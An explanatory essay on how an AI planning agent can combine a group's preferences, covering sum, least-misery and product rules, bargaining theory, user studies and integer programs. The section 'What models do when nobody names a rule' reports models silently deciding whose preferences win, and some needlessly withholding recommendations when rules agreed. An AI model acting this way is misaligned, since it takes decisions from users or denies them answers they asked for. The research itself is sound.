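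A better argument for the least-misery rule applies to small groups. PolyLens, an early film recommender, used the rule on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. This is plausible, since it is hard to enjoy a museum with a visibly miserable friend. But if so, Ana, Ben and Chloe's scores of 9 are too high, because they gave them without thinking about Dev's mood. The agent could ask them to score the museum again with Dev in mind and then add up the new scores.

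Prioritarians take a more moderate view, on which a gain matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. In the formula that Greaves gives, the agent adds up

$$f(U_1) + f(U_2) + \dots + f(U_N),$$

where $f$ rises more and more slowly as the score goes up. If $f$ is the square root, the museum narrowly beats the boat, by 10 to 9.94. If $f$ is the logarithm, the boat wins, and the rule is the same as the product rule. The garden wins only if low scores count extremely heavily, for example if $f(U) = -1/U^6$. Least misery is the limit of making the curve ever steeper in this way.

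But the friends' scores don't determine which curve the agent should use. MusicFX used one that bends the other way. Users rated radio stations on a five-point scale, and the system converted the ratings to 0 to 4 and then squared them to widen the gap between popular and less popular stations. If the agent squared the friends' scores, climbing would move ahead of the garden, by 114 to 100. A prioritarian can reply that the sum rule also uses a particular curve, a straight line, and that this choice needs a justification too.

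### Nash's argument for the product

The product rule comes from the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two equally skilled bargainers should expect to reach if both get a score of 0 without one. He assumed that they would never settle for a deal if another was better for both, and that they would gain equally if their situations were symmetric. He also assumed that the outcome wouldn't change if deals they hadn't chosen were removed, or if either person's scores were expressed in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two scores.

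The proof rescales each person's scores so that the deal with the largest product gives both of them exactly 1. No other deal can then have a total above 2. If one did, the bargainers could agree on a gamble with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the first one, and the product of their average scores would be above the maximum of 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and contains no total above 2. If every point in the square were available, they would agree on 1 each. Removing the points that aren't available makes no difference, so they agree on 1 each in the original problem too.

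In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 points to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

The product rule therefore responds to proportional changes. If the friends switch from the museum to the boat, three of their scores each fall by 22% and Dev's quadruples, so the product rises. The boat would still win if five people shared Ana's tastes instead of three, but with six, the museum would win. The least-misery rule would pick the garden even if sixty people shared her tastes.

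A score of 0 needs a definite meaning here. Nash sets it at what each person gets if the group fails to agree. Suppose each of the friends would score an afternoon alone at 3. The museum is then worse for Dev than an afternoon alone. Multiplying everyone's gains over 3 gives the boat $4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 1 = 64$ and the garden $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$, so the boat beats the garden. If Dev would instead score an afternoon alone at 4, he gains nothing from the boat and its product is 0, so the garden wins with $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1 = 8$.

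It is realistic that people with good alternatives do better in a negotiation, but it isn't obviously fair that a more attractive evening at home should give Dev more say over where everyone goes. One defense is that the plan is worthless if Dev doesn't turn up.

The conditions are also open to dispute. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four axioms for two bargainers also leads to exactly one solution, which differs from Nash's. Nash's proof also assumes that people can choose between deals by lottery. If the friends allowed lotteries and a score of 0 meant no outing, a seven-in-eight chance of the boat and a one-in-eight chance of the museum would give the highest product, about 1,381 instead of 1,372. That gain is hardly enough to justify a lottery.

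### Arrow's theorem and the limits of rankings

People may find it easier to rank the activities than to score them. Ana surely knows that she prefers the museum to the boat, but she may not know by how many points. The agent might therefore be able to use rankings instead of scores.

Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and that it meets two conditions. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts the preferred option higher. The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

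Under majority rule, a group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the museum first, then the boat, then the garden. Ben ranks the boat first, then the garden, then the museum. Chloe ranks the garden first, then the museum, then the boat. Two of the three prefer the museum to the boat, two prefer the boat to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the museum.

The Borda count avoids circles by giving each option a point for every option below it in a person's ranking. But irrelevant options can change the result. If the four friends consider only the museum and the boat, the museum wins by 3 points to 1. If they also consider three activities that Ana, Ben and Chloe rank below both, and that Dev ranks below the boat but above the museum, the boat wins by 13 to 12, although nobody has changed their mind about the museum or the boat.

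Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If Dev had scored the museum 7, the boat 8, the garden 9 and climbing 10, all four rankings would be the same as before, but Dev would have a good time at the museum. In Masthoff's example, three viewers rate one programme 10, 1 and 10, and they all rate the others 9. Two of them prefer the first programme, but they gain only one point each from it, while the third viewer loses eight.

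The sum rule uses this extra information and meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores. It works for any table of scores, ranks one plan above another when everyone scores it higher, compares two plans using only the scores for those two, and gives no single member the power to always decide the result. But the agent has to assume that one person's points are comparable with another's.

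### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Suppose Dev uses a different scale, so the agent should have multiplied Dev's scores by 3 or added 2 to each. Either adjustment would preserve Dev's ranking of the activities but might change the group's choice.

| Rule | Original scores | Dev's scores × 3 | Dev's scores + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Museum (28) | Climbing (36) | Museum (30) |
| Least misery | Garden (5) | Boat (7) | Boat (6) |
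| Product | Boat (1,372) | Boat (4,116) | Museum (2,187) |

The sum rule depends on the size of each person's points but not on where their scales start, because adding 2 to all of Dev's scores raises every total by 2. With the product rule, the starting point matters and the size of the points doesn't, since multiplying all of Dev's scores by 3 multiplies every product by 3. Both changes can affect the result under least misery. Higher scores even hurt Dev under this rule, because Dev no longer looks worst off and the others get the boat.

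In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explains that adding up scores requires comparing differences, such as whether Dev gains more from switching to the boat than Ana loses. Finding the worst-off person requires comparing levels, such as whether Dev at the museum is worse off than Ana in the garden. If each person's scores also measure the size of their own gains and losses, then comparable levels make differences comparable too. For example, if a 9 means the same for Ana and Ben, and so does a 5, then the difference of 4 points must mean the same for both. With such scores, anyone who rejects the sum rule because people's gains aren't comparable can't fall back on least misery.

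Harsanyi names the economist Lionel Robbins as a very influential sceptic about comparing different people's welfare. Arrow, in a review of Rawls's book, also asked how anyone can know enough about other people's welfare to apply a principle of justice. Harsanyi replies that people make these comparisons all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert considers which friend would enjoy it most. They may well get it wrong, but that doesn't make the judgement meaningless. Harsanyi admits, however, that if a group of people claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it as much as they say.

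Another way to make scores comparable is to look for a natural unit of happiness. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* revives the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in the smallest increments a person can notice. An agent planning for Saturday is unlikely to have time to measure these. It could instead give everybody the same description of the scale, for example that 0 means they would rather stay at home and 10 means one of the best afternoons of the year. This makes the scores more comparable but doesn't guarantee that everybody uses the scale the same way.

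### Normalised scores and weights

Another way to deal with different scales is to normalise the scores by converting them to a common range. Masthoff divides each viewer's total from a series of programmes by the highest total they could have had. In one example, John gets 43 points out of a possible 47 and Mary gets 40 out of 41. John has more points, but Mary has the higher normalised score, at 98% to his 91%.

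This assumes that everyone likes their best option equally. Masthoff points out that this assumption fails for someone who dislikes everything. If a viewer rates four programmes 2 and all the others 1, showing those four counts as 100% satisfaction, even though the viewer dislikes them.

Normalised scores also depend on which options are on the list. If the agent divides each friend's scores by their highest one, the museum beats the boat by 3.10 to 2.73. If it then removes climbing, Dev's highest score falls from 10 to 5, so each of his points counts twice as much. The museum's lead shrinks to 3.20 against 3.13, even though climbing was not going to be chosen. Friends can also benefit from suggesting or hiding options to change the scale, a kind of misreporting that the agent has to watch for.

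An agent can also deliberately count some people more than others. INTRIGUE, a system that suggested sights to groups of tourists, gave extra weight to subgroups such as children and disabled visitors. Masthoff mentions that someone might deserve more say on their birthday. Extra weight for a disabled visitor might correct the scores, if a badly chosen sight causes them more trouble than the scores show. Extra weight for a birthday is a favour that the others should agree to, because a birthday doesn't change what a point is worth to anybody.

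How the agent should apply weights depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, it multiplies each person's scores by their weight. Under the product rule, multiplying would not change the choice, so the agent has to use the weight as an exponent. Counting Dev twice then means squaring Dev's scores. Under least misery, doubling Dev's scores would work against Dev, because Dev would appear to be doing well and the choice would move from the garden to the boat. To give Dev priority under that rule, the agent could divide Dev's scores instead.

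### The price of fairness

If the agent uses a fairer rule than the sum, the total usually falls. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) credits Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis with a measure of this loss, which they introduced in 2011. The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that a group gives up:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest total} - \text{total under the fairer rule}}{\text{highest total}}.$$

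"The Price of Fairness" measures the fraction of the highest possible total score that a group loses by using a fair rule. The paper applies this measure to max-min fairness, which is the least-misery rule, and to proportional fairness, which is closely related to the product rule. For the four friends, the museum has the highest total, 28. The product rule picks the boat, with a total of 25, and so loses 3/28, or about 11%. Least misery picks the garden, with a total of 20, and loses 8/28, or about 29%.

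The loss in total score can grow with the size of the group. If 19 people shared Ana's tastes and Dev were the only exception, the garden's total would be 42% lower than the museum's. The product rule would pick the museum in a group of that size, so there would be no loss in total score, but Dev would again score only 1.

The price of fairness is a share of a total, so it depends on the same comparisons between people as the sum rule. If the agent triples Dev's scores, climbing has the highest total, at 36. The boat's total is again 3 points below the highest, but the highest now belongs to an activity that Dev loves and the others dislike. The measure also counts every departure from the highest total as a loss, which a follower of Rawls would dispute. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) themselves call the idea of a "right" objective fairly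 nebulous.

It also helps to compare what some members lose with what others gain. If the group goes to the boat instead of the museum, Ana, Ben and Chloe lose 2 points each and Dev gains 3. If it goes to the garden instead of the boat, the same three lose another 2 points each, but Dev gains only 1. Someone who thinks the first change is worthwhile could therefore reasonably reject the second.

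## Which rule people find fair, and who should choose it

The sum rule, the product rule and the least-misery rule all have serious arguments in their favor, but each leads to a different place for the four friends. Researchers have therefore also asked people which outcomes they find fair.

### Choosing for a group and judging the choice

Masthoff gave 39 students a table in which three viewers, John, Adam and Mary, rated ten video clips from 1 to 10. The students had to choose which clips the three should watch together if there was time for one, two, and so on up to seven. John and Mary both gave clip A a 10, but Adam gave it a 1, so how soon the students included it would show how much they minded making one person miserable.

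Nobody put clip A first. Almost everyone started with a clip that the viewers had rated 9, 9 and 8. Seven students' choices matched the sum rule throughout, five matched least misery, and five matched average without misery. Another six matched least misery until the last clip. The rules lead to the same choices for many of the clips, so a match doesn't prove that a student had that rule in mind. But the students who matched the sum rule had often written additions on their papers, and one who matched average without misery explained that no rating should be below five.

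Ten students ranked a dominated clip above a better one. Eight of them chose a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7. Two of the eight said they were looking at the disparities between the ratings, and Masthoff concludes that these students put fairness before pleasure. Some people would evidently disagree, but an agent should probably drop dominated plans anyway, since the more equal clip gives Adam three points less and Mary two points less without giving John any more.

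In Masthoff's second experiment, 22 university staff imagined watching clips with two friends, using the same clip ratings as before. Each participant saw three finished sequences and judged how satisfied each viewer would be, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the product rule's sequence never got a satisfaction score below 4. After this experiment, Masthoff dropped least misery from the list of promising rules, although it had been popular with the students.

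The evidence for dropping it is weak. The two rules' sequences differed only in the sixth clip. The product rule picked one rated 10, 3 and 7, and least misery picked one rated 6, 6 and 5. Only seven or eight people judged each sequence. The participants' reasons may be more informative. Almost all of them mentioned whether a viewer got to see their favourite clips. Even the most-pleasure rule, which would send the friends climbing, produced a sequence that left no viewer dissatisfied on average. A sequence of six clips has room for something that each person loves, but one free afternoon doesn't.

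### Different rules for different groups

*Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best rule depends on how a group's tastes are distributed. Each of the 288 participants saw four fictional groups of five friends, who had each rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5, and one recommendation for each group. The same rule produced all four recommendations a participant saw. Participants judged whether each recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the members would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied, giving 1,152 assessments in total.

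The six rules were the sum, least misery, most pleasure, approval voting, turn-taking and a majority rule. In turn-taking, the members take turns picking their favourites. The majority rule scores each restaurant by the rating most members gave it.

| Kind of group | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All five are similar | Turn-taking and most pleasure did best |
| Divergent | All five differ | The sum did best |
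| Minority | Four are similar, one differs | Most pleasure did worst |
| Two camps | Similar within each camp, different between them | Turn-taking and majority did best, then least misery |

The "most pleasure" rule does well in a uniform group because a restaurant that one member loves will probably suit the others too. In a group with two camps, the sum was among the weaker rules. Participants gave lower ratings to the recommendations for divergent and minority groups, where a restaurant that suits everyone is harder to find.

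The four friends are a minority group, with Dev as the odd one out, so these results are evidence against climbing. They don't show whether the museum or the garden is better. The sum seemed to do best in minority groups, but its lead wasn't statistically significant. Barile and colleagues didn't test the product rule, which picks the boat.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers used a scenario closer to the friends' situation, in which one of four people disagreed with the rest about three restaurants. Its 399 participants rated least misery as fairer than majority and approval voting. But when Tran and colleagues used the same scenario in 2019, least misery did worse than both. Barile and colleagues suggest that the studies' different methods explain the different results. Tran's participants each saw all six rules, so they could compare them, and they rated the explanation that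 came with a recommendation instead of the recommendation itself. If these differences in method are enough to reverse the order, no single survey can show which rule people find fairest.

In the larger experiment, participants judged the rule's fourth choice of restaurant, because the friends in the scenario went out every month and had already been to its top three. In the uniform group that Barile and colleagues print, whose members supposedly agree, the sum rule's fourth choice is a restaurant that two of the five friends rate only 2 out of 5. This setting is realistic for monthly dinners, and turn-taking only makes sense when there are several turns, but the results are a weaker guide to a single afternoon.

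### A model that predicts people's judgments

If the best rule depends on the group, an agent could choose a rule for each group separately. Waterschoot and colleagues built a system that does this, using the 1,152 assessments:

1. They set aside 890 of the assessments for training. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote several short justifications for the scores that people had given, which turned the 890 assessments into 5,318 training examples.
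2. They trained two small models to read a group's ratings and a recommendation, and to produce a justification and a score. They kept the model whose scores had the more human-like distribution, a version of OLMo-3-7B.
3. For a new group, each of the six rules recommends a restaurant. The model scores every recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus, as if five people had judged it.
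4. The system averages these scores and presents the recommendation with the highest average.

The check in the second step is weak, because it compares the overall spread of the model's scores with the spread of people's scores. A model that handed out human scores at random would pass it easily, without having any idea which recommendations people like. The better evidence comes from a new study with 284 people, who judged recommendations for 16 new groups in the same way as before. Each participant saw the recommendations of only one rule, or only those that the model had picked. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3:

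| Recommendation from | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's pick | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's picks scored highest on fairness and consensus, and turn-taking scored slightly higher than them on satisfaction. The differences among the top rules are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which typically varied by more than 1.5 points around these averages. Across all groups, the choice of rule had a statistically significant effect only on consensus. The kind of group had a much larger effect on all three measures.

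The model helped most in groups with two camps, where participants found its picks significantly fairer than those of the sum rule or approval voting. Across all 16 groups, it picked the sum rule's recommendation six times and turn-taking's four times, so it often did what a good fixed rule would have done. It also has to run 30 times for each group, which can take several minutes. For a series of dinners, plain turn-taking would do nearly as well and be much easier to explain.

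### Members of real groups

The participants in these studies judged plans for groups they didn't belong to. An outsider can calmly weigh Dev's 1 for the museum against the three 9s in the friends' table, but Ana, who has to spend the afternoon with Dev, may find that harder. Barile and colleagues acknowledge that group members might judge differently, especially when the recommendation isn't the best one for them.

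Mezei and Eickhoff (2017), in *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups*, studied 26 real groups of three. The participants played the card game Uno while listening to ten songs drawn from their own favourites, and each privately rated every song from 1 to 5. Each group then had to agree on a joint rating for each song. The plain average of the three private ratings predicted the joint rating with a typical error of about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.3 points for the lowest of the three.

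This is some evidence for the sum rule, which ranks options in the same order as the average. But the result is partly due to the lowest rating usually being below whatever three people agree on. What matters for choosing a song is how well a method puts the songs in order. When Mezei and Eickhoff compared the methods on this, the average scored 0.94 out of 1 and the lowest rating scored 0.92.

A joint rating also isn't necessarily fair. One participant privately gave a song 5 stars, then went along with the group's 3 without saying they had liked it. When two members had the same taste, they tended to suppress the third member's opinion. An agent that learned its rule from what groups agree on would learn to do the same to Dev.

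Other studies of real groups give only a rough idea of which rule to use. *User-centered evaluation of strategies for recommending sequences of points of interest* (2019) compared ways of planning sightseeing for 40 real groups and found significant differences in recommendation quality. *GREAT* presents a tool that records what the members of a live group suggest, view and mark as favourites. Its developers tried it with 72 people in 18 groups. Studies like these may eventually show whether outsiders' preferences hold for people in real groups. For now, the evidence supports avoiding the most-pleasure rule unless everyone has similar tastes, but it doesn't single out one rule for a group like the four friends.

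### What models do when nobody names a rule

Du tested whether language models leave the choice of rule to the people concerned. In each test case, two people have scored five options and want a joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 cases use invented scores, and half use real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In 1,200 of the cases, the sum rule and least misery pick different options.

Du gave every case to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus under three conditions. In the first, the user only asked for a recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to check back if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach and explain it briefly.

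The models can leave the decision to people, but they rarely do unless told to. When the user just asked for a recommendation, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the conflict cases. When the user kept the choice of approach, the models picked an option in only one of 3,600 responses. They almost always listed which option each approach would lead to and asked which approach to use. When the user delegated the choice, the models always picked an option.

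The next table shows how often each model's choice matched the sum rule in the conflict cases. Nearly all of the other choices matched the least-misery rule.

| Model | Invented scores, unspecified | Invented scores, delegated | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
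| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In one case, the first person rates option C 1 and option D 4, and the second rates C 9 and D 4. C has the higher total, 10 to 8, but D is better for the person who is worse off. When the choice was left to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. Both answers are defensible, but the two people's evening would depend on which company's product they used.

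It would also depend on chance. When Du repeated the same request without specifying a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice about twice as often when Du presented the same numbers as a choice of restaurant or trip. So the models don't seem to have a settled rule, and the table doesn't show that one model is utilitarian and another protects the worst-off. The effect of delegation is also uncertain, because only the delegated requests asked for an explanation, and having to explain a choice may change it.

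### Asking the group first

An agent that picks a rule without telling the friends decides for them whether three people's enjoyment outweighs one person's bad afternoon, and they may never realise there was a decision to make. That is a strong reason to ask them first. But questions take time, and the friends wanted an agent partly to avoid negotiating.

The agent can save them trouble by trying several rules and asking only if the results differ, but it has to decide which rules to try. In 400 of Du's cases, the two people had different favourites, but the sum and least misery picked the same option. When the user kept the choice of approach, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a recommendation in 1% of these cases, compared with 20% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 65% for Claude Sonnet 5. Holding back can be justified, since a third rule might pick another option. But if the agent considers enough rules, one will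 nearly always pick a different option, and the agent will ask nearly every time. Qwen 3.6 Plus also held back needlessly in 17% of cases where both people had the same favourite.

The question also has to make sense to people who have never heard of an aggregation rule. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) found in *With Friends Like These* that the rule behind a recommendation affects how well people understand it. The agent could ask whether the friends would rather have the most enjoyment overall, even if one of them has a bad time, or a plan that nobody minds much.

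When the friends choose the rule also matters. If they already know the scores, each can work out which rule gives them the best afternoon. Of the sum, product and least-misery rules, the sum suits Ana, Ben and Chloe best, and least misery suits Dev best. If they vote on the rule, the sum wins three to one and they go to the museum, just as if they had voted on the activity. Dev could object that nobody had agreed to choose the rule by majority vote. The group would then have to decide how to choose the rule, and they could disagree about that too.

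Asking only the person who is typing is even worse. In Du's test, one of the two people speaks for both. In the case with options C and D, that person gets 1 point under the sum rule and 4 under least misery. If a model shows this person both results and asks which rule to use, it is in effect letting one side choose the outcome.

It is therefore better to ask everyone before they score the activities, when nobody knows for certain who will be in the minority. This resembles the thought experiments of Harsanyi and Rawls, although Dev probably already has some idea who it will be. But an early agreement may not hold. Some of Mezei and Eickhoff's groups decided in advance to use the average, and several of them discussed individual songs anyway. One group couldn't agree on how to vote and settled for the average only after a long discussion. People may have good reasons to reconsider once they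 see what a rule does in practice, so the agent shouldn't hold them to the agreement if they all want to drop it.

Some groups have a member whose preferences count for more, such as a parent who is paying for the holiday. The agent shouldn't assume this from age or status. Masthoff told 21 of the 39 students that Adam was the 81-year-old grandfather of the other two viewers, expecting them to give his ratings more weight. This information made no significant difference, and one student said they had partly ignored his ratings because of his age. In *You do not decide for me*, a study of travel recommendations, the 200 participants were generally satisfied with the rules they saw but were sensitive to one that let a single member dictate the choice.

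If the friends can't agree on a rule, or don't want to think about it, the agent needs a default. It should announce the default before anyone gives scores, and anyone should be able to challenge it. A reasonable default is to pick the option with the highest total score among those that give everyone at least a minimum score. Several of Masthoff's students chose this way without being told to, and the sum did well in the groups that Barile and colleagues found hardest to please. With a minimum of 4, the friends would go on the boat. They might still argue about the minimum, since Dev would do slightly better if it were 5, but that is a smaller disagreement than whether to maximise the total.

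Whatever rule the group chooses, the agent should write it down and apply it explicitly the next time. Models apply a stated rule reliably in small cases like these. An agent that decides afresh every Saturday might favour the majority one week and the worst-off person the next, and nobody could give Dev a reason for the change.

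## Computing the best plan for the group

When a group is choosing among four activities for one free afternoon, the agent can put the options in a table and apply any of the rules directly. A three-day city trip with opening hours, bus rides and a budget allows far more plans than anyone could list. For a trip like this, the agent has to define exactly which plans the group's wishes permit and how to score them, so that a program can search for the best one.

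### An integer program for three afternoons

Suppose the friends have three free afternoons and don't mind repeating an activity. The agent can write this down as an integer program, which in its simplest form consists of yes-or-no variables, linear constraints on them and a linear quantity to maximise. Let $x_{a,t}$ be 1 if the group does activity $a$ on afternoon $t$, and 0 otherwise. Four activities and three afternoons make twelve variables. The group does exactly one thing each afternoon, so

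$$\sum_a x_{a,t} = 1 \quad \text{for every afternoon } t,$$

where the sign $\sum$ means adding up over all activities. Person $i$'s total for the whole plan is

$$S_i = \sum_{a,t} U_i(a)\, x_{a,t}.$$

Activities that the group doesn't do have a variable of 0 and add nothing. Under the sum rule, the agent maximises $S_1 + \dots + S_N$.

Hard preferences and facts about the world become further constraints:

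| Wish or fact | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Chloe can't climb | $x_{\text{climbing},t} = 0$ for every $t$ |
| The boat doesn't run on the second afternoon | $x_{\text{boat},2} = 0$ |
| Ben can spend at most $B$, and activity $a$ costs $c_a$ | $\sum_{a,t} c_a x_{a,t} \le B$ |
| Nobody will do the same thing twice | $\sum_t x_{a,t} \le 1$ for every $a$ |
| Ana will climb only after an afternoon on the boat | $x_{\text{climbing},t} \le \sum_{s<t} x_{\text{boat},s}$ for every $t$ |

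In the last row, the right-hand side is 0 until the group has been on the boat, so the climbing variable must be 0 too. Van den Briel, Kambhampati and Vossen collected such translations for the PDDL3 planning language at the 2006 ICAPS workshop, though they hadn't yet built them into a planner.

They also showed how to handle soft preferences. If Ana would like to see the museum at least once, the agent adds a yes-or-no variable $p$ with the constraint

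$$p \ge 1 - \sum_t x_{\text{museum},t}$$

and subtracts a penalty times $p$ from Ana's total. If the plan includes the museum, $p$ can be 0, and the search will set it to 0 because that scores better. If the plan leaves the museum out, $p$ has to be 1 and Ana's total falls. Each person with such a wish needs a separate $p$.

Travel times take a little more work. Let $h_i$ be the time at which the group starts visit $i$, $d_i$ the length of the visit, and $r_{ij}$ the travel time from $i$ to $j$. Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the group goes straight from $i$ to $j$. In a slightly adapted form, the constraint that Sylejmani and colleagues use for sightseeing tours is

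$$h_i + d_i + r_{ij} \le h_j + Q(1 - v_{ij}),$$

where $Q$ is a very large number. If the group goes from $i$ to $j$, the term with $Q$ vanishes, and visit $j$ can't start before the group has arrived. Otherwise $Q$ makes the right-hand side so large that the constraint has no effect.

### Least misery and the product in linear form

The lowest of four totals isn't a linear function of the variables, so the least-misery rule needs one extra variable, $z$. The agent maximises $z$ under the constraints

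$$z \le S_i \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

Since $z$ can't exceed anybody's total, its largest possible value for a given plan is the worst-off person's total. Maximising $z$ therefore finds the plan in which the worst-off person's total is highest.

For the three afternoons, the highest possible $z$ is 15, and four plans reach it:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, boat, climbing | 17 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
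| Boat, boat, climbing | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Museum, garden, climbing | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Garden, garden, garden | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The search may return any of them, including the three gardens, which all the other plans dominate. To avoid this, the agent can run a second search for the plan with the highest sum among those that give everyone at least 15. This returns museum, boat and climbing, with a sum of 69. A plan found this way is never dominated, because any plan that dominated it would also give everyone at least 15 and would have a higher sum.

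The product rule becomes easier with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product has a larger logarithm, so maximising $S_1 \times \dots \times S_N$ is the same as maximising

$$\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_N.$$

For a single afternoon this is already linear, because the agent can work out the logarithms before the search starts. The boat gets 7.22, the museum 6.59, the garden 6.44 and climbing 4.09.

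Over several afternoons, $S_i$ depends on the plan, and its logarithm is a curve. If all scores are whole numbers, the agent can replace the curve with straight lines without losing any accuracy. It adds a variable $y_i$ for each person and requires

$$y_i \le \log k + (S_i - k)\big(\log (k+1) - \log k\big)$$

for every whole number $k$ from 1 up to one less than the highest possible total. Each line joins two neighbouring points on the curve. The curve bends downwards, so at any whole number the lowest of these lines touches the curve exactly. If Dev's total is 12, for example, the largest $y$ that all the lines allow is $\log 12$. Maximising the sum of the $y_i$ gives the plan with the largest product, which for the friends is the boat every day, with $21 \times 21 \times 21 \times 12 = 111{,}132$. The method needs everyone's total to be at least 1, since 0 has no logarithm.

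### Scoring the whole plan instead of each afternoon

An agent could avoid much of this by choosing each afternoon separately. It would pick the garden every time under the least-misery rule, because the garden has the highest minimum on any single day, and everyone would end up with 15. But the museum, the boat and climbing together give Ana 17, Ben 18, Chloe 19 and Dev 15, so choosing day by day leads the group to a dominated plan. The agent rejects climbing because it is bad for Ana and the museum because it is bad for Dev, without considering that one makes up for the other.

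Applying the product rule one day at a time can lead to the same mistake. Suppose two people score three activities 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 4 and 4. On a single day, the last activity has the largest product, 16 against 9. Over two days, choosing it twice gives each person a total of 8, while doing each of the other two once gives each person 10. With the sum rule, the agent can plan each day separately if no constraint links the days, because maximizing each day's sum also maximizes the sum for the whole plan. The friends would then go to the museum three times. If a budget or a ban on repeats links the days, the agent has to search over whole plans even with the sum rule.

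Taking turns can leave some members worse off than another plan would, with no gain to anyone else, even though it seems a simple way to be fair over time and did well in the restaurant studies. If Ana, Ben and Dev each choose one afternoon, the group goes to the museum twice and climbing once, for totals of 19, 20, 21 and 12 for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Three afternoons on the boat would give 21, 21, 21 and 12, which is better for Ana and Ben and no worse for the others. The problem remains if Chloe chooses a fourth afternoon, because three museums and a climb give 28, 29, 30 and 13, while one museum and three boats give 30, 30, 30 and 13. Nobody picks the boat on their turn because it is everyone's second or third choice.

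These comparisons rely on adding up each person's scores, which is open to dispute because it assumes that Ana enjoys a third afternoon in the museum as much as the first, and that a very good afternoon makes up for a very bad one. Under the plan of museum, boat and climbing, Ana and Dev each have one afternoon that they score 1. If the friends find that unacceptable, the agent can exclude any activity that someone scores below 4. Only the boat and the garden remain, and spending all three afternoons in the garden becomes the best plan for the worst-off person.

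Dev might just as easily prefer one wonderful afternoon to three mediocre ones with the same total. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) describes a fairness standard that fits this preference, under which a package is fair if each member likes at least $m$ of its items. This adds one constraint per person to the integer program. If $m$ is 1 and "likes" means a score of 7 or more, the plan with the highest sum is museum, museum and climbing, the same plan that three boats dominated. Whether that plan is a mistake depends on whether a 10 is worth more to Dev than two and a half 4s, which only Dev can judge.

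### Making up for earlier outings

Often the agent doesn't know how many more times a group will meet, so it can't plan all the occasions at once. It can still remember who lost out. Felfernig and colleagues describe a formula for this. Let $f_i$ be the share of past decisions that respected person $i$'s preferences, and $\bar f$ the average of these shares over the group. Before the next decision, the agent changes person $i$'s weight to

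$$w_i' = w_i\,(1 + \bar f - f_i).$$

In the paper's example, a group has made eight decisions. Four respected one member's preferences, six respected another's, and all eight respected a third's. The average share of decisions is 0.75, so the member with the lowest share gains 25% in weight, the member with the highest share loses 25%, and the other member's weight stays the same.

Suppose the four friends start with equal weights, use the sum rule and go to the museum on the first Saturday. If a score of at least 5 counts as respecting someone's preferences, the shares are 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe and 0 for Dev. The first three friends' weights fall to 0.75 each, and Dev's rises to 1.75. With these weights, the boat scores 22.75 for the second Saturday and the museum scores 22, so the group chooses the boat.

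Dev scores the boat only 4, so the shares stay the same, and the later plans depend on which weights the agent applies the formula to. If it uses the original equal weights each time, Dev's advantage stays at 2.33 and the group goes on the boat every Saturday from then on. If it uses the latest weights, the changes multiply, so Dev's advantage rises to 5.4 and the group goes climbing on the third and fourth Saturdays. By then all four have had their way half the time, but Dev still counts for more than seven times as much as anyone else, so they go climbing again. An agent that uses such a formula should therefore start from the original weights and let the correction fade as people catch up.

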